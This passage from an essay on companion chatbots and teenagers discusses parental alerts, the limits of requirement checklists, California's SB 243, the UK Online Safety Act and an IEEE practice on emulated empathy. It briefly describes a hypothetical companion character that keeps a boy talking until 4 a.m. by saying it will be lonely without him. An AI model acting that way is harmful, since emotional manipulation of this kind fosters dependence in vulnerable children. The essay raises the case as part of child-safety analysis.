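The main danger is that a parent will rely on the alerts. Suppose that 10 of 100 teenagers with linked accounts have a dangerous conversation in a month, and the parents of 5 of them get an alert. Of the 95 parents who get no alert, 5 have a child who had such a conversation. The probability of a dangerous conversation is therefore about 5% when there is no alert, down from 10% overall, but a parent may assume it is zero. That would be overtrust, and it could lead her to ask her child fewer questions than she did before she linked the accounts.

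More complete alerts would also have a drawback. A 13-year-old who expects her mother to hear about every question she asks about her body may stop asking, or open a secret account. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) cites a study in which 63% of teenagers and young adults who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

### What a checklist leaves out

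The 63% figure can support opposite conclusions, because some of those young people might have talked to a parent or a doctor if they had not had a chatbot, while others might have talked to no one. A checklist would not distinguish the two groups, but the young people could probably say what they would otherwise have done.

Their accounts also show that the same feature can be good for one child and bad for another. Moore and colleagues, two clinical psychologists and a child psychiatrist, imagine a girl who cannot sleep for worry about a friend, talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes and then falls asleep. Constant availability helps her, but it harms a boy who talks to a character until 4 a.m. because the character says it will be lonely without him. An auditor who records only that the app is available at night cannot tell whether it is helping or harming a child.

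Children also know things about their own lives that an auditor does not. If a child uses a companion because no one at school talks to her, removing it satisfies a safety requirement but leaves her isolated. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, an auditor checking a list of requirements would have counted the change as an improvement, and it probably was one. But some users may have lost the only place where they talked about their problems. Asking them could have shown which of them needed someone else to talk to, though it would not have shown that the app was safe.

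Children also lose out if they do not trust a system that deserves trust. Suppose that 100 distressed teenagers have access to a chatbot that puts everyone who confides in it in touch with a counsellor. If 40 trust it enough to confide, 40 get help. If news about Character.AI puts them off all chatbots and only 15 confide, 25 fewer get help, even though this chatbot was not at fault. The requirements definition correctly classifies the chatbot as trustworthy in both cases, but it gives the makers no reason to find out why teenagers stay away. They would have to measure perceived trustworthiness for that.

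### What the law requires

Current rules for companion chatbots are based on requirements. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is one of the few laws written specifically for them. It requires operators to have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

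One duty, which covers users in general, depends on user perception. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into believing it was human. This reasonable person resembles the well-informed user in one version of the perception definition, but the law uses the standard to decide when a duty applies, not whether the chatbot deserves trust. High ratings from real users would not excuse an operator from any of these duties.

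The reminders may not address what teenagers misunderstand, because Bangor University's figures suggest that most already know a companion has no feelings. They would probably learn more from a reminder that the company keeps the conversation and might one day sell it.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. Ofcom explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot and no other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A companion that talks to one child in private could meet all three conditions. Because the conditions concern what the software can do, a chatbot may be exempt even if thousands of children treat it as their closest friend. Ofcom says that only the government and Parliament can change its powers, and that it is supporting the government as it considers this.

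Even a law that covered every companion chatbot would have to deal with harm that develops slowly. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that some vulnerabilities arise only through continued interaction, so nobody can fully specify them in advance, and that the EU's AI Act is poorly suited to such harm. For example, a teenager who was in no special danger when she downloaded an app may be very dependent on it six months later.

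In June 2026 the engineering body IEEE published a recommended practice on "emulated empathy", meaning the imitation of care, in AI that companies market as companions or assistants. The chair of the group that wrote it argues in Tech Policy Press that regulators therefore do not have to write requirements from scratch. The practice treats a chatbot's ability to seem caring as something that needs ethical scrutiny, whereas users in a survey would probably count it in the chatbot's favour.
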